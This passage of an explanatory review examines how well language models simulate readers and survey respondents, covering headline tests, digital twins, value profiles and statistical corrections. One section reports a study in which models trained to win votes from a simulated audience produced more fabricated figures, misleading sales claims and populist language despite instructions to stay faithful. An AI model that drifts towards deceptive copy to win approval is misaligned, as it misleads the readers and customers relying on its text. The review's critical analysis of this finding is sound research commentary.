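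Feroz and Kunst compared simulated answers with real people's answers, so the gap between what people say and what they do can't explain these errors. A model may detect that a headline has become more neutral and predict that a conservative would like it more, while a real conservative may hardly notice the change. For someone choosing between two headlines, the first experiment is more worrying, because relying on the simulation would have meant choosing a rewrite that had no effect.

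Simulated audiences have done better in other studies. Jung and An cite two 2026 preprints in which simulated users with profiles based on behaviour or other data matched the direction of past test results 70% to 80% of the time. Those profiles contained more relevant information than age and gender, which fits the finding about reading history. They also cite a study in which uncorrected model outputs recovered only 39% of an effect in the Upworthy data, so simulated effects can be too small as well as too large.

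### Training a model to win over a simulated audience

Simulated readers can judge existing text, but a company could also use their judgments to train the model that writes it. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested the effects of this training on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Their instructions were to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

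The audience was GPT-4o mini answering as 20 different readers, each described in a short biography. The paper prints two of the biographies, and both describe film characters, one of them Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions of a text, the simulated readers voted between them, and El and Zou trained the model on the winner. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the simulated readers' comments on both versions.

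The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the simulated audience liked the trained model's text no better than the original model's. The last two columns give the share of texts that GPT-4o judged to have each problem, before and after training.

| Task | Win rate: Qwen / Llama | Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | 50.5% / 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
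| Campaign statements | 53.0% / 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Campaign statements | 53.0% / 54.9% | Populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media posts | 57.5% / 52.4% | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media posts | 57.5% / 52.4% | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

El and Zou report that Qwen's social media posts gained 7.5% in engagement and contained 188.6% more disinformation. The 7.5% gain means that its posts won 57.5% of the votes against its own earlier posts, and the 188.6% increase is a rise from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024. Llama's win rate also rose, but disinformation in its posts fell by more than a quarter.

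"Disinformation" here means that a text contained figures that weren't in the source. That includes a fabricated death toll, but it would also include a correct number from the model's training data. Populist language isn't necessarily deceptive. For sales, the check was for unfair or deceptive claims, such as when one trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention the material.

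Most of the problems became more common in both models, despite the instruction to stay faithful. It is less clear how closely this rise is linked to success. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won barely any more votes, so some of the rise may be a side effect of the training rather than a result of becoming more persuasive.

El and Zou also repeated the experiment with simulated audience profiles that listed only age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. The models again won more votes, and on average misrepresentation increased by 18% and populist language by 19%. But campaign disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. So part of the seemingly general effect of competing for an audience depends on how the researchers described that audience.

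El and Zou tested one of the gains on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which pitch in each pair would make them more likely to buy. One pitch came from the original Llama model and the other from the version trained with text feedback. Participants chose the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time (520 of 925 cases), compared with 55.9% for the simulated audience. El and Zou consider this strong evidence that the gains apply to real people.

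The evidence is encouraging, but weaker than the p-value of .00016 implies. That calculation treats all 925 choices as independent, although about 19 people judged each pair of pitches. If everyone had agreed on every pair, there would effectively be only 49 observations, and the standard error would be about seven points, which is larger than the gain. The true uncertainty is somewhere between these extremes. Participants also only said what they would buy, without spending any money.

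The test on people doesn't show that deception helped sell anything. Only about 2.6% of the trained model's pitches contained misrepresentation, so a sample of 49 would include one or two. People may have preferred the new pitches because they were livelier or more specific.

El and Zou didn't test the campaign statements or social media posts on real readers, so those gains show that the models learned what GPT-4o mini prefers when it plays these characters. El and Zou acknowledge that a simulated audience may favour text in its own style. Training can make such a flaw worse, because it rewards the writing model for whatever the simulated readers overrate. If simulated readers react to small changes that people ignore, as in Feroz and Kunst's first experiment, the writing model could keep improving its score without persuading more people.

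The increase in fabricated figures is in the texts themselves, so it holds whether or not the simulated audience was realistic. A company that trained its writing model this way could end up with less honest copy that sells no better. Real readers might punish false claims, or they might not notice them. Training on real clicks would remove the errors of the simulated audience but not the incentive to mislead, and Jung and An warn that their own model could help people write more effective clickbait.

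## Opinion surveys: simulated respondents compared with real ones

Many of the earlier comparisons relied on a few annotators per text. Opinion surveys supply much larger reference groups, so a few unusual people can't decide the result. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used data from 14,704 respondents to the General Social Survey, which tracks American attitudes, and 91,774 respondents to the World Values Survey in 63 countries.

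These results apply only partly to simulated readers, because answering a policy question is a different task from judging a text. Simulating survey answers is easier in one respect, because party loyalty predicts political opinions much better than age or race predicts how offensive someone finds a comment. It is harder in another, because a comment contains much of the information needed to judge it, while a survey question gives little hint of how people will answer.

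### The first silicon samples

In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) credit Argyle and colleagues (2023) with introducing *silicon sampling*, the method of replacing survey respondents with a language model. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the profiles of people who had answered the American National Election Studies between 2012 and 2020. According to *AI-generated survey data*, an overview of this research, the simulated votes correlated with the real ones at .90 to .94, but the method failed for independents.

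This was a strong result for a model trained only to predict text. But party affiliation predicts how most Americans vote, so a model that relied on little else would also have done well. Independents are a harder test because their profiles don't include a party affiliation that predicts their vote.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 answer questions about feelings towards social and political groups, using profiles that included demographics and politics. The answers varied much less among simulated people with the same profile than among real ones. Bisbee and colleagues also compared regression coefficients, which estimate how much a characteristic such as party or age contributes to an answer. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), 48% of the coefficients from the simulated data differed significantly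 from those in the human data, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. About 15% of all the coefficients would therefore have led a researcher to the opposite of the correct conclusion.

### Familiar questions and unfamiliar ones

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), which tested whether *digital twins*, simulated respondents meant to copy real people, could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults, and the results varied by AI model. These errors were in addition to the exaggerated group differences and near-universal answers described earlier. Pew's work is interviewing people, which it considers essential to measuring opinion, so it has a stake in the result, but its surveys are a demanding benchmark.

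Four experiments by Verasight show more precisely where the errors arise. The company has a commercial interest in human surveys, but Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tried to build the strongest digital twins they could and reported where the twins succeeded.

In the first experiment, Morris (*Your Polls On ChatGPT*) used short profiles of 1,500 real respondents and found average errors between 4 and 23 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-4o mini's estimate of Trump's approval rating was only about four points off, but the model predicted approval for about 20% of the people who disapproved of him. On a less familiar question, whether to limit local zoning rules to allow more homes, its answers favored the less popular side and included almost no "don't know" responses.

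Giving the model more information about each person didn't reliably improve its predictions. For the second experiment, Verasight switched to GPT-5 and added each person's voting record and opinion of Trump's tariffs. Predictions of the midterm vote improved, but predictions of Trump's approval got worse. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* gives an error of 11.3 points on immigration.

The third experiment covered 52 questions, most of them not about politics. GPT-5.2's average error was 14.5 percentage points per answer option. The questions had about six options each, so the errors on a typical question add up to about 85 points. Every point missing from one option is added to another, so about 42% of the simulated answers would have to move to a different option to match the real ones.

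For the fourth experiment, Morris and colleagues sampled 1,000 people from US census records. They used statistical models, fitted to about 15,000 Verasight interviews, to give each person a likely party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances, and news habits. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each simulated person was to choose each answer to 16 questions. The error averaged 6.6 points but varied widely.

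| Question | Average error per answer option |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate people would vote for in Congress | 1.8 points |
| Trump's approval rating | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Voting for a third-party candidate for Congress | 10.1 |
| The federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The first two errors are close to what a real poll of 1,000 people would produce by chance. Morris and colleagues estimated this chance error by repeatedly drawing 1,000 respondents from their own data and comparing each sample with the full set.

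Simulation is also least necessary for these questions. Party, ideology and past vote capture more than 95% of the variance in presidential approval, and the profiles contained all three. A simple regression given the same profiles might have done as well. The model was least accurate where answers depend on knowledge of an issue or on recent news, such as the events in Venezuela, which happened after its training data ended.

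Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 lowered the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A larger sample reduces random error, which is only about two points for 500 real people on an evenly split question, but it can't remove an error that all the simulated people share. A company's advertising that its panel has thousands of simulated respondents is therefore little evidence that the panel is more accurate.

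Two changes did help. Asking the model to reason through each profile before answering lowered the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. The second change was to ask the model directly what share of the population would choose each option, then shift all the simulated respondents halfway towards that estimate. This helped most on difficult questions about recent events. As with headlines, adding the model's direct forecast improved on role-play alone.

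Morris and colleagues attribute 3.6 points of the 6.6-point error to the statistical models that assigned political attitudes and the other 3.0 to the language model. But errors from two sources can partly cancel, so they don't simply add up. If the two were independent, the language model's part would be closer to 5.5 points, and better profiles might improve the results less than this breakdown suggests.

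### Do simulated groups differ too much or too little?

In Verasight's fourth experiment, the simulated parties differed too little from one another, whereas Pew's simulated groups differed too much. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, because the model pulled every party's answers towards an even split. Much of this error cancelled out in the overall result, since the simulated Democrats were too conservative and the simulated Republicans too liberal.

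In October, Pipeline Mag's AI-written article *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (2026) pointed out a similar contradiction. It contrasts the July preprint by Chen and colleagues with *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents*, published that month by Nielsen Norman Group, a user research consultancy.

Chen and colleagues tested two Claude and two Llama models on 10 American and 16 international questions. The models exaggerated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold. In 50% to 72% of cases, the group most in favour of something according to the simulated answers was the wrong one. In up to 41% of cases on the international questions, the models produced a difference between groups that real people didn't show. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

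The most extreme example is confidence in banks. Pipeline Mag reports that between 13% and 24% of real Americans trust banks a great deal, depending on their politics. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real answers, but up to 67% in the models' answers.

The models probably both exaggerated the differences between groups and flattened the spread within them. A rise from 1.5% to 67% means that the differences between groups grew about elevenfold relative to the spread within them. If the differences grew fourfold, the spread within each group must have shrunk to about a third of its real size. The models answered for only about 100 people per question, and small samples make groups look more different than they are. With seven political groups, though, this would add only about six percentage points.

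Nielsen Norman Group used an open-ended question to ask 604 technology and design professionals and 120 simulated ones what they would call the job of studying people's needs and turning the findings into product recommendations. About 70% of the real professionals and 84% of the simulated ones used a term containing "UX" (user experience). The simulated respondents gave about a dozen different labels, compared with more than 50 from the real ones, partly because there were only a fifth as many simulated respondents.

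Pipeline Mag reports that 44% of real product managers used UX terms, compared with 93% of simulated ones. It describes the difference between jobs as shrinking in the simulation, but relative to the overall figures, the difference reversed. Real product managers used UX terms less than the average respondent, while simulated product managers used them more. The number of simulated product managers was probably small, so the reversal could be partly chance.

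Pipeline Mag suggests that models may exaggerate differences linked to identity, such as politics, and flatten those linked to jobs. That may be true, but it doesn't explain Verasight's result, because party is closely tied to identity. How a model turns what it has learned about a group into answers probably matters at least as much. The invented figures below show how a model can exaggerate or flatten the same real differences.

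| How the model answers | Real share saying yes: group A / group B | Simulated share: group A / group B | Gap: real → simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives each group's most common answer | 45% / 55% | 0% / 100% | 10 → 100 points |
| Gives each group's most common answer | 60% / 80% | 100% / 100% | 20 → 0 points |
| States cautious probabilities | 20% / 80% | 35% / 65% | 60 → 30 points |

A model that tends to give each group's most common answer exaggerates the difference between groups when they lean in different directions and erases it when they lean the same way. "UX" could easily be the most common answer in every job, even among product managers, because the other answers are spread over dozens of labels. This tendency can't explain everything Chen and colleagues found, because some of their prompts asked for probabilities instead of a single answer.

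The third row resembles Verasight's fourth experiment, in which the model stated probabilities. The profiles may also have contributed, because Morris and colleagues used separate models to predict party, ideology and past vote from demographics and location. For example, half the people in a demographic group might be Republicans, and the same half might have voted for Trump. If separate models assign party and vote, only about half of the simulated Republicans will be Trump voters. A language model given many such mixed profiles would reasonably place Republicans near the middle.

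This would also explain a result that Morris and colleagues call paradoxical. Black voters, young people and college graduates lean heavily Democratic, yet the model didn't pull them towards an even split as it did with the parties. Race, age and education came directly from the census records, so they weren't scrambled. Rerunning the study with the party and vote of real individuals would show how much of the problem came from the profiles.

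A user can't tell from a panel's overall result which error it makes. Pipeline Mag recommends checking group differences on a small human sample, and cites the roughly 100 respondents per question in the study by Chen and colleagues. But the models simulated those respondents, and the human figures came from the full surveys. With 50 people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference is about ten points. A check that small could detect a reversal like the one among product managers, but not the difference of 11 points or less in real Americans' confidence in banks.

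### Consistent answers and correct ones

A simulated survey that gives the same result every time is *reliable*, but it is *valid* only if that result matches what the survey is meant to measure. Jahn, Klinke and colleagues measured both reliability and validity in a study summarised in the research-centre blog post *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026).

Researchers repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They collected three samples of real people through the recruitment site Prolific and generated 21 simulated datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, for a total of 11,648 observations on 123 variables. They then checked how often the results stayed consistent from one wave to the next.

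| Sample | Share of consistency checks passed |
|---|---|
| Simulated, whole batch from one prompt | .59 |
| Simulated, respondents generated one after another | .75 |
| Simulated, varied profiles first, then a larger sample | .86 |
| Real people | .87 |

With the best method, the simulated survey was as consistent as the human one. But its agreement with the human answers barely improved, and averaged below .50 in nearly all simulated conditions. Repeating a simulated survey therefore can't confirm its result.

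The low agreement could have two causes. The simulated panel may contain the wrong mix of people, or it may have the right mix but assign them the wrong answers. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* calls these the wrong "who" and the wrong "what". Jahn and colleagues let the models invent the respondents, so both could have happened. Weighting a panel to match the population can fix the first problem but not the second. Some of the disagreement may also come from the reference group, which was recruited on Prolific and may not eat or shop like the general public.

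### Digital twins and interview-based agents

A short profile may fail because it contains too little about the person. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of this. The researchers built digital twins of real Americans by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to 500 questions, which covered topics including demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences and took people almost two and a half hours on average to answer. They then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the people and their twins.

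The twins' answers were 75% accurate, on a scale where an exact match scores 100% and answers further apart score lower. Random answers were 63% accurate. When people from the same panel answered other questions twice, their two answers matched at 82%. The twins therefore covered about two thirds of the distance between random answers and people's own consistency. Their accuracy was 92% of people's consistency, but random answers would reach 77% on that measure.

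Twins given only 14 demographic facts were about as accurate as those given all 500 answers, and the difference was not statistically significant, so most of that accuracy didn't come from knowing the individual. The longer profile did help the model tell people apart. Across outcomes, the average correlation between people and their full twins was about .20, higher than with demographics alone. On a measure of how much people felt a lack of control, the correlation rose from .11 to .56, while accuracy rose only from 89% to 91%.

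The two measures diverge because a twin can score well on accuracy by making safe guesses. If nearly everyone answers close to the middle, a twin that always answers near the middle will be accurate but won't show who is above or below average. A correlation of .20 is also modest, and means that the twins' answers account for about 4% of the differences between people. Even so, Peng and colleagues estimate that a conventional machine-learning model would need about 180 people's answers to the new study to do as well. That is an advantage for a company that has no answers yet and wants to know which customers to approach first.

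The full profiles didn't improve estimates of a population's average answers, which were off by .35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues compare that with the error from asking ten people. Their comparison is generous to the simulated respondents because it squares the average error when it should average the squared errors, which always gives a figure at least as large. By the stricter calculation, the estimates were at best about as accurate as asking eight people.

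The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, although the longer profiles reduced this difference. The twins did better on social and personality questions than on political ones. They were also more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance, so even a balanced panel of twins would represent some customers or voters better than others.

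Agents built from interviews have produced more encouraging results. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 people and had GPT-4o answer questions as each of them, using the transcript as the profile. On the General Social Survey, the agents predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own earlier answers. Open conversation can bring out reasons and experiences that a questionnaire never asks about, which may partly explain this success. However, *AI-generated survey data* notes that the interviews gave no advantage in economic games, where people make choices about money.

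The 85% is not directly comparable with Peng and colleagues' results. Park and colleagues tested existing surveys and experiments, which may have been in the model's training data, while many of Peng and colleagues' 19 studies were new. Park and colleagues also report a correlation higher than .20, but they calculated it across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for each question. A model that gave everyone the national average answer to each question could have a high correlation across questions, because some statements are more popular than others, even though it couldn't distinguish between people.

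Gallup is developing agents built from interviews and ordinary survey answers. It describes the pooled answers of a bank of agents as an approximation of a random sample of people, and is still testing where the approach works, introduces bias or fails. Such agents make further questions cheaper to ask, but building them still requires long interviews with real people.

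## Using data from real readers to replace or correct the profile

Hu and Collier found that demographic background explains only a small part of the variance in ratings, so even a model that used it perfectly would predict individuals' ratings poorly. A profile that explains 10% of the variance reduces the typical prediction error by only about 5%, because √0.90 is about 0.95. For the offensiveness ratings, where background explained 2.9%, the reduction is about 1.5%.

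Models often fall short of even this limit. Hu and Collier gave several models the backgrounds of 600 respondents to the 2012 American election survey and had them predict the respondents' answers to 21 questions. One of the best models captured about 81% of the variance that a linear regression on the same information explained. But where the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the models' predictions often explained none, and nine of the ten annotation datasets Hu and Collier examined are in that range.

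A researcher who has some human ratings can run the same regression before building a simulation to estimate how much a profile could add. If it could add very little, the researcher will need other information about individual readers to predict their ratings.

### Learning from past labels

The most direct replacement for a profile is a record of how the reader has labelled other texts. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five datasets with a total of 147,648 labels by 2,614 annotators. The labels are ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary ID number, or both.

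When the texts were new but the model had already seen other labels by the same annotators, demographics improved its predictions on all five tasks. The annotators' ID numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to the IDs made no substantial difference. An ID number contains no information about a person's background, so the model must have learned each annotator's habits from their labels.

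Orlikowski and colleagues then tested the models on annotators who were not in the training data. Neither the ID nor the demographics gave more than a negligible improvement over the text alone. An ID can't help with an annotator the model hasn't seen, but demographics should have helped if the model had learned how background relates to ratings.

The earlier gain from demographics seems to have come from identifying individual annotators. Demographics helped most with annotators whose combination of attributes was unique, because the profile then works like an ID, and gave no consistent gain for annotators with common combinations. In the offensiveness data, for example, 17 annotators were White women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was an Asian man in his fifties with a graduate degree.

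Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that people with rare backgrounds might also have had experiences that affect their judgments more, but the large gain from plain ID numbers makes recognition the more likely explanation. A shortage of training annotators probably doesn't fully explain the failure with new people. The sentiment model was trained on 1,036 annotators and did no better with new ones than the offensiveness model, which was trained on only 183.

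Recognizing individual annotators may also explain the gain that Zhang and Çöltekin got from rich combinations of attributes, since all but one of the 2,316 annotators in their hate speech data appear in the training set. Their comparison model, which didn't use demographics, learned each annotator separately, often from 20 or fewer labels. Adding a simple ID to their own classifier, or testing it on new annotators, would show whether it had learned about groups or individuals.

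Fine-tuning on past labels is therefore a good way to extend the judgments of a fixed panel to new texts. It also reduces flattening, since the ID versions came closer to the real spread of ratings on texts that divided people. But the best models' scores were only moderate, and the method can't simulate readers from a group that nobody has recruited. Training on clicks doesn't require identifying individuals, but it predicts only how the audience responds as a whole.

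### Describing a reader's values

A model fine-tuned on reader ID numbers needs more training for each new reader. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) instead had Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of a person's past ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. They trained a second model, Gemma 2 9B, to predict ratings from such descriptions. They tested it on people who were not in its training data, using a description based on some of each person's ratings to predict the rest.

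They measured how much each kind of information reduced the model's *loss*, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the rating the person chose. For example, if the loss is .90 with no information about the reader, .80 with the reader's past ratings and .83 with a value profile, then the ratings reduce it by .10 and the profile by .07. The profile therefore keeps 70% of the useful information in the ratings.

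In the four large datasets, value profiles, which describe a reader's values based on their past ratings, kept more than 70% of the useful information in those ratings. Demographics generally gave a small and statistically insignificant improvement, but they did better than value profiles in a survey of political opinions, where party and ideology are highly predictive. Past ratings did best overall, so the main reason to turn them into a description is that readers can check it and correct anything that seems wrong, which they can't do with an ID number.

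Sorensen and colleagues also found that a few descriptions could represent many readers. For the chatbot conversations in DICES, assigning each rater to one of two profiles kept 60% of the useful information. One profile described a high tolerance for offensive language and the other a strong reaction to negativity. With four profiles, each demographic category was spread almost evenly across the groups. In the opinion survey, by contrast, one group consisted almost entirely of conservatives.

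A panel for judging chatbot safety might therefore work better if its readers differ in how easily they take offence rather than in age and race. For a political survey, ideology is still a sensible trait to start with.

The word "values" may be an overstatement, because some profiles simply record rating habits, such as tolerance of profanity. Sorensen and colleagues tested each profile only on the task it came from, so a profile based on hate speech ratings may not predict how the same person would react to an advertisement. A profile's quality also depends on the model that writes it, and profiles written by two smaller Gemma models didn't help on DICES.

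Given two profiles and two sets of predictions, Gemini matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time. This suggests that the profiles affect predictions in a sensible way, but Gemini had also written the profiles, so the test needs repeating. The simulated raters were less useful for predicting which texts would cause disagreement. They explained less than 20% of the variance in disagreement, partly because the human data had only about five raters per text.

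### Generated life stories

Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, argues that many simulations fail because researchers tell an instruction-tuned model to play a role. The alternative is to give a base model one person's life story and let it continue in that person's voice. This can make the profile longer without adding data about the reader.

The base model writes the stories itself, from open prompts such as "Tell me about yourself". Kang then estimates the demographics of each story's narrator and matches the narrators to real survey respondents. For respondent i and story j, the strength of a match is

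w(i, j) = Π P(narrator j has respondent i's answer to demographic question l)

where the product runs over all the demographic questions. Suppose the respondent is a woman aged 30 to 44 with a college degree. If one story's narrator fits these three facts with probabilities of .9, .6 and .5, the match is .27. A story with probabilities of .7, .8 and .9 scores .50 and is the better choice. The simplest version gives each respondent the best story available, while another uses each story at most once and maximises the total.

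Kang reports that base models given matched stories came closer to the answers of Pew's American panel than models given other kinds of profile, including for under-represented groups. The answers from the models given matched stories were also more consistent with each other. Later experiments used longer stories in interview form and an instruction-tuned model to filter out poor ones. They reproduced partisans' exaggerated beliefs about what the other side thinks of them.

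These stories can make simulated people with the same demographics differ from one another, which could reduce flattening. But they can't make predictions about a real respondent more accurate than the matched facts allow, because the model invents everything else in the story. A respondent matched to a narrator who grew up on a farm may never have seen a farm.

The preference for base models fits Occhipinti and colleagues' finding that profiles helped those models more consistently. But that study used one-line profiles and text ratings, whereas Kang's comparison with the Pew panel used opinion questions. Having models rate the same comments with life stories, one-line profiles and no profile would show whether the advantage carries over to simulated readers.

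### Reader types based on test answers

Some simulations are meant to predict what readers understand rather than what they like. In *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) set out to measure how much people learn from science news. They had 30 science and engineering students answer six questions on each of 30 topics, before and after reading a news article, a paper's abstract or a post on X.

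The researchers used the answers to identify five types of reader, such as the "heavy abstainer", who rarely risks an answer, and the "confident guesser". They turned each type into a profile and used each profile in proportion to how common its type was among the students. The only demographic detail in the profiles is that the reader is a college student.

The table shows what happened as the researchers added features to the simulation, with answers from before and after reading combined.

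| | Correct | Incorrect | "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% |
| Model answering directly | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% |
| + reader types | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% |
| + answering from a short memory of the text | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% |
| + an "I do not know" option | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% |
| + stating probabilities for each answer | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% |

The reader types alone barely changed anything. Telling a model to skim and not to check details doesn't remove its knowledge. Limiting the model's memory and letting it express uncertainty worked much better. The types may matter more in the full simulation, but Soós and colleagues didn't test the simulation without them.

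Matching the overall percentages also didn't make the simulation good at comparing texts. Its estimates of how much students had learned correlated at only .26 with the real gains, even though the researchers had adjusted it to fit the same students' answers.

They then used the simulated readers to choose training examples for a model that writes science news. In a new study, people who read its articles answered 88.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 85.5% for articles from the strongest automatic baseline. Scores rose by almost the same amount after reading (45.7 against 44.6 percentage points), but the trained model's articles did better on a measure that adjusts for what readers already knew (.777 against .719, p = .048).

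This doesn't establish that the simulated readers caused the improvement. It could have come from the training itself, because the baseline was a different writing system and the researchers didn't show people articles from a model trained on the unfiltered examples. They did make that comparison with simulated readers, where filtering raised the gain from .149 to .168. But simulated gains were only weakly correlated with human gains on individual topics, so this result can't establish whether filtering helped human readers.

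### Turning written reactions into ratings

A model may also judge a text or product reasonably but express that judgment badly as a number. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs result. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash the demographics of respondents to 57 surveys about personal care products, and asked how likely they were to buy each product. When the models had to choose a number from 1 to 5, they typically chose 3, while most real consumers chose 4 or 5.

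The researchers therefore let the models write a short reaction and compared it with five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. A separate model turned the texts into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Let c_r be the similarity between the reaction and the statement for rating r, and c_min the lowest of the five similarities. The probability of each rating is

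p_r = (c_r − c_min) / Σ_j (c_j − c_min)

For example, similarities of .30, .32, .38, .46 and .44 become probabilities of 0%, 5%, 20%, 40% and 35%. The main results are averages over six sets of reference statements.

In the table, the ranking score is the correlation between the simulated and real averages for the products, divided by the correlation between two random halves of the human respondents. Similarity compares the distributions of answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

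| Model, product information and method | Profile | Ranking score | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, image, number | Yes | 81.7% | .26 |
| GPT-4o, image, reaction that GPT-4o then rated | Yes | 84.7% | .72 |
| GPT-4o, image, reference statements | Yes | 90.2% | .88 |
| GPT-4o, text only, reference statements | Yes | 82.5% | .84 |
| GPT-4o, text only, reference statements | No | 47.4% | .91 |
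| Gemini, image, reference statements | Yes | 90.6% | .80 |
| Gemini, image, reference statements | No | 15.5% | .91 |

The 90% corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about .72, so the simulated averages account for about half of the variance between products. Judging from the published figures, the best possible score is about 110% to 115%, not 100%. Both halves of the human sample contain random error, so a model that predicted every product's true average exactly would agree with one half better than the other half does.

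Removing the profile made the rankings much worse, so this is one of the clearest successes for demographic profiles. Maier and colleagues suggest that without a detailed profile, models rate almost everything favorably and underuse the product information. Both simulated and real consumers with budget problems were less willing to buy.

However, each simulated panel copied the demographics of the people who took the corresponding survey. If some surveys had more people with money problems than others, the profiles would have helped predict the average regardless of the product. Showing every product to the same set of simulated consumers would rule this out.

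The match in distributions is weaker evidence for the profiles, because the match was best without profiles, when every simulated consumer had the same prompt. Much of the spread must therefore come from the conversion formula, which divides even a single reaction among several ratings. A simulated group can have a realistic spread of answers even if its members don't disagree as real people do.

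Maier and colleagues call their method training-free, but they adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit the same 57 surveys, so its accuracy on new surveys is uncertain. On a different question, about the product's relevance, Gemini's ranking score was 82% with reference statements and 91% when Gemini rated its own reactions. The comparison with conventional machine learning was also uneven. A classifier trained on half of the surveys scored 65% on ranking, but it received only demographics and three broad facts about each product, not the description given to the language models.

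### Correcting an average with a small human sample

A small set of human ratings can also correct a model's estimate directly, without making the model a better reader. *Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method for doing this when a researcher wants a group's average judgment of a large collection of texts. The model rates every text, and people from the group rate a random sample of them. The average difference between the two on that sample then corrects the model's average:

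estimate = model's average on all texts + average of (human rating − model rating) on the texts people also rated

In an invented example, a model rates the offensiveness of 10,000 comments from 0 to 1, and its ratings average .48. People from the group rate 200 of those comments, one person per comment. On these 200, the model's ratings average .50 and the people's average .42. The model's average is therefore .08 too high on the sample, and the corrected estimate of the group's average for all 10,000 comments is .48 − .08 = .40.

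The people's ratings alone would have given an estimate of .42. The corrected estimate is lower because the model rated the 200 comments slightly higher than the whole collection, which suggests that the sample happened to be somewhat more offensive than average.

How much the model helps depends on how much its errors vary from one comment to the next. Suppose the human ratings have a standard deviation of .30 and the errors one of .20:

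people alone: standard error = .30 / √200 = .021

corrected estimate: standard error ≈ .20 / √200 = .014

The model's average adds almost no uncertainty because it covers 10,000 comments. Getting a standard error of .014 from human ratings alone would take about 200 × (.30/.20)² = 450 ratings, so using the model improves precision as much as slightly more than doubling the human sample.

If the errors had a standard deviation of .35, the estimate would still be right on average, but its standard error would be .025, higher than with the 200 human ratings alone. Using the model would lose as much precision as discarding about a quarter of those ratings, since 200 × (.30/.35)² is about 147.

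Researchers can avoid most of this loss by multiplying the model's ratings by a weight in both parts of the formula. A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and 0 gives the human average alone. With the best weight and a very large collection, n human ratings combined with the model's ratings give an estimate about as precise as n / (1 − R²) human ratings would alone, where R² is the share of the variance in human ratings that the model's ratings explain.

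Hu and Collier measured this R² for GPT-4 on four tasks, with and without the annotators' profiles. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the formula to their figures.

| Task | R², no profile | R², with profile | Worth of 200 ratings, no profile | Worth of 200 ratings, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of tweets | .56 | .53 | 455 | 426 |
| Politeness of emails | .34 | .33 | 303 | 299 |
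| Toxicity of online comments | .16 | .12 | 238 | 227 |
| Irony | .03 | .05 | 206 | 211 |

The benefit of adding model predictions to real ratings ranges from the equivalent of more than doubling the sample to almost nothing, and giving the model a reader profile barely changes it. Newer models may do better, but disagreement between readers limits how much they can add. For the offensiveness ratings, differences between comments explained about 29% of the variance, so even a model that predicted every comment's average rating exactly would make 200 single ratings only as informative as about 280.

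The correction also removes any error that is the same for every text. In the 23-model comparison, much of the effect of profiles was a general rise or fall in a model's ratings, which the correction would remove. A profile is worth adding here only if it makes the model's remaining errors vary less.

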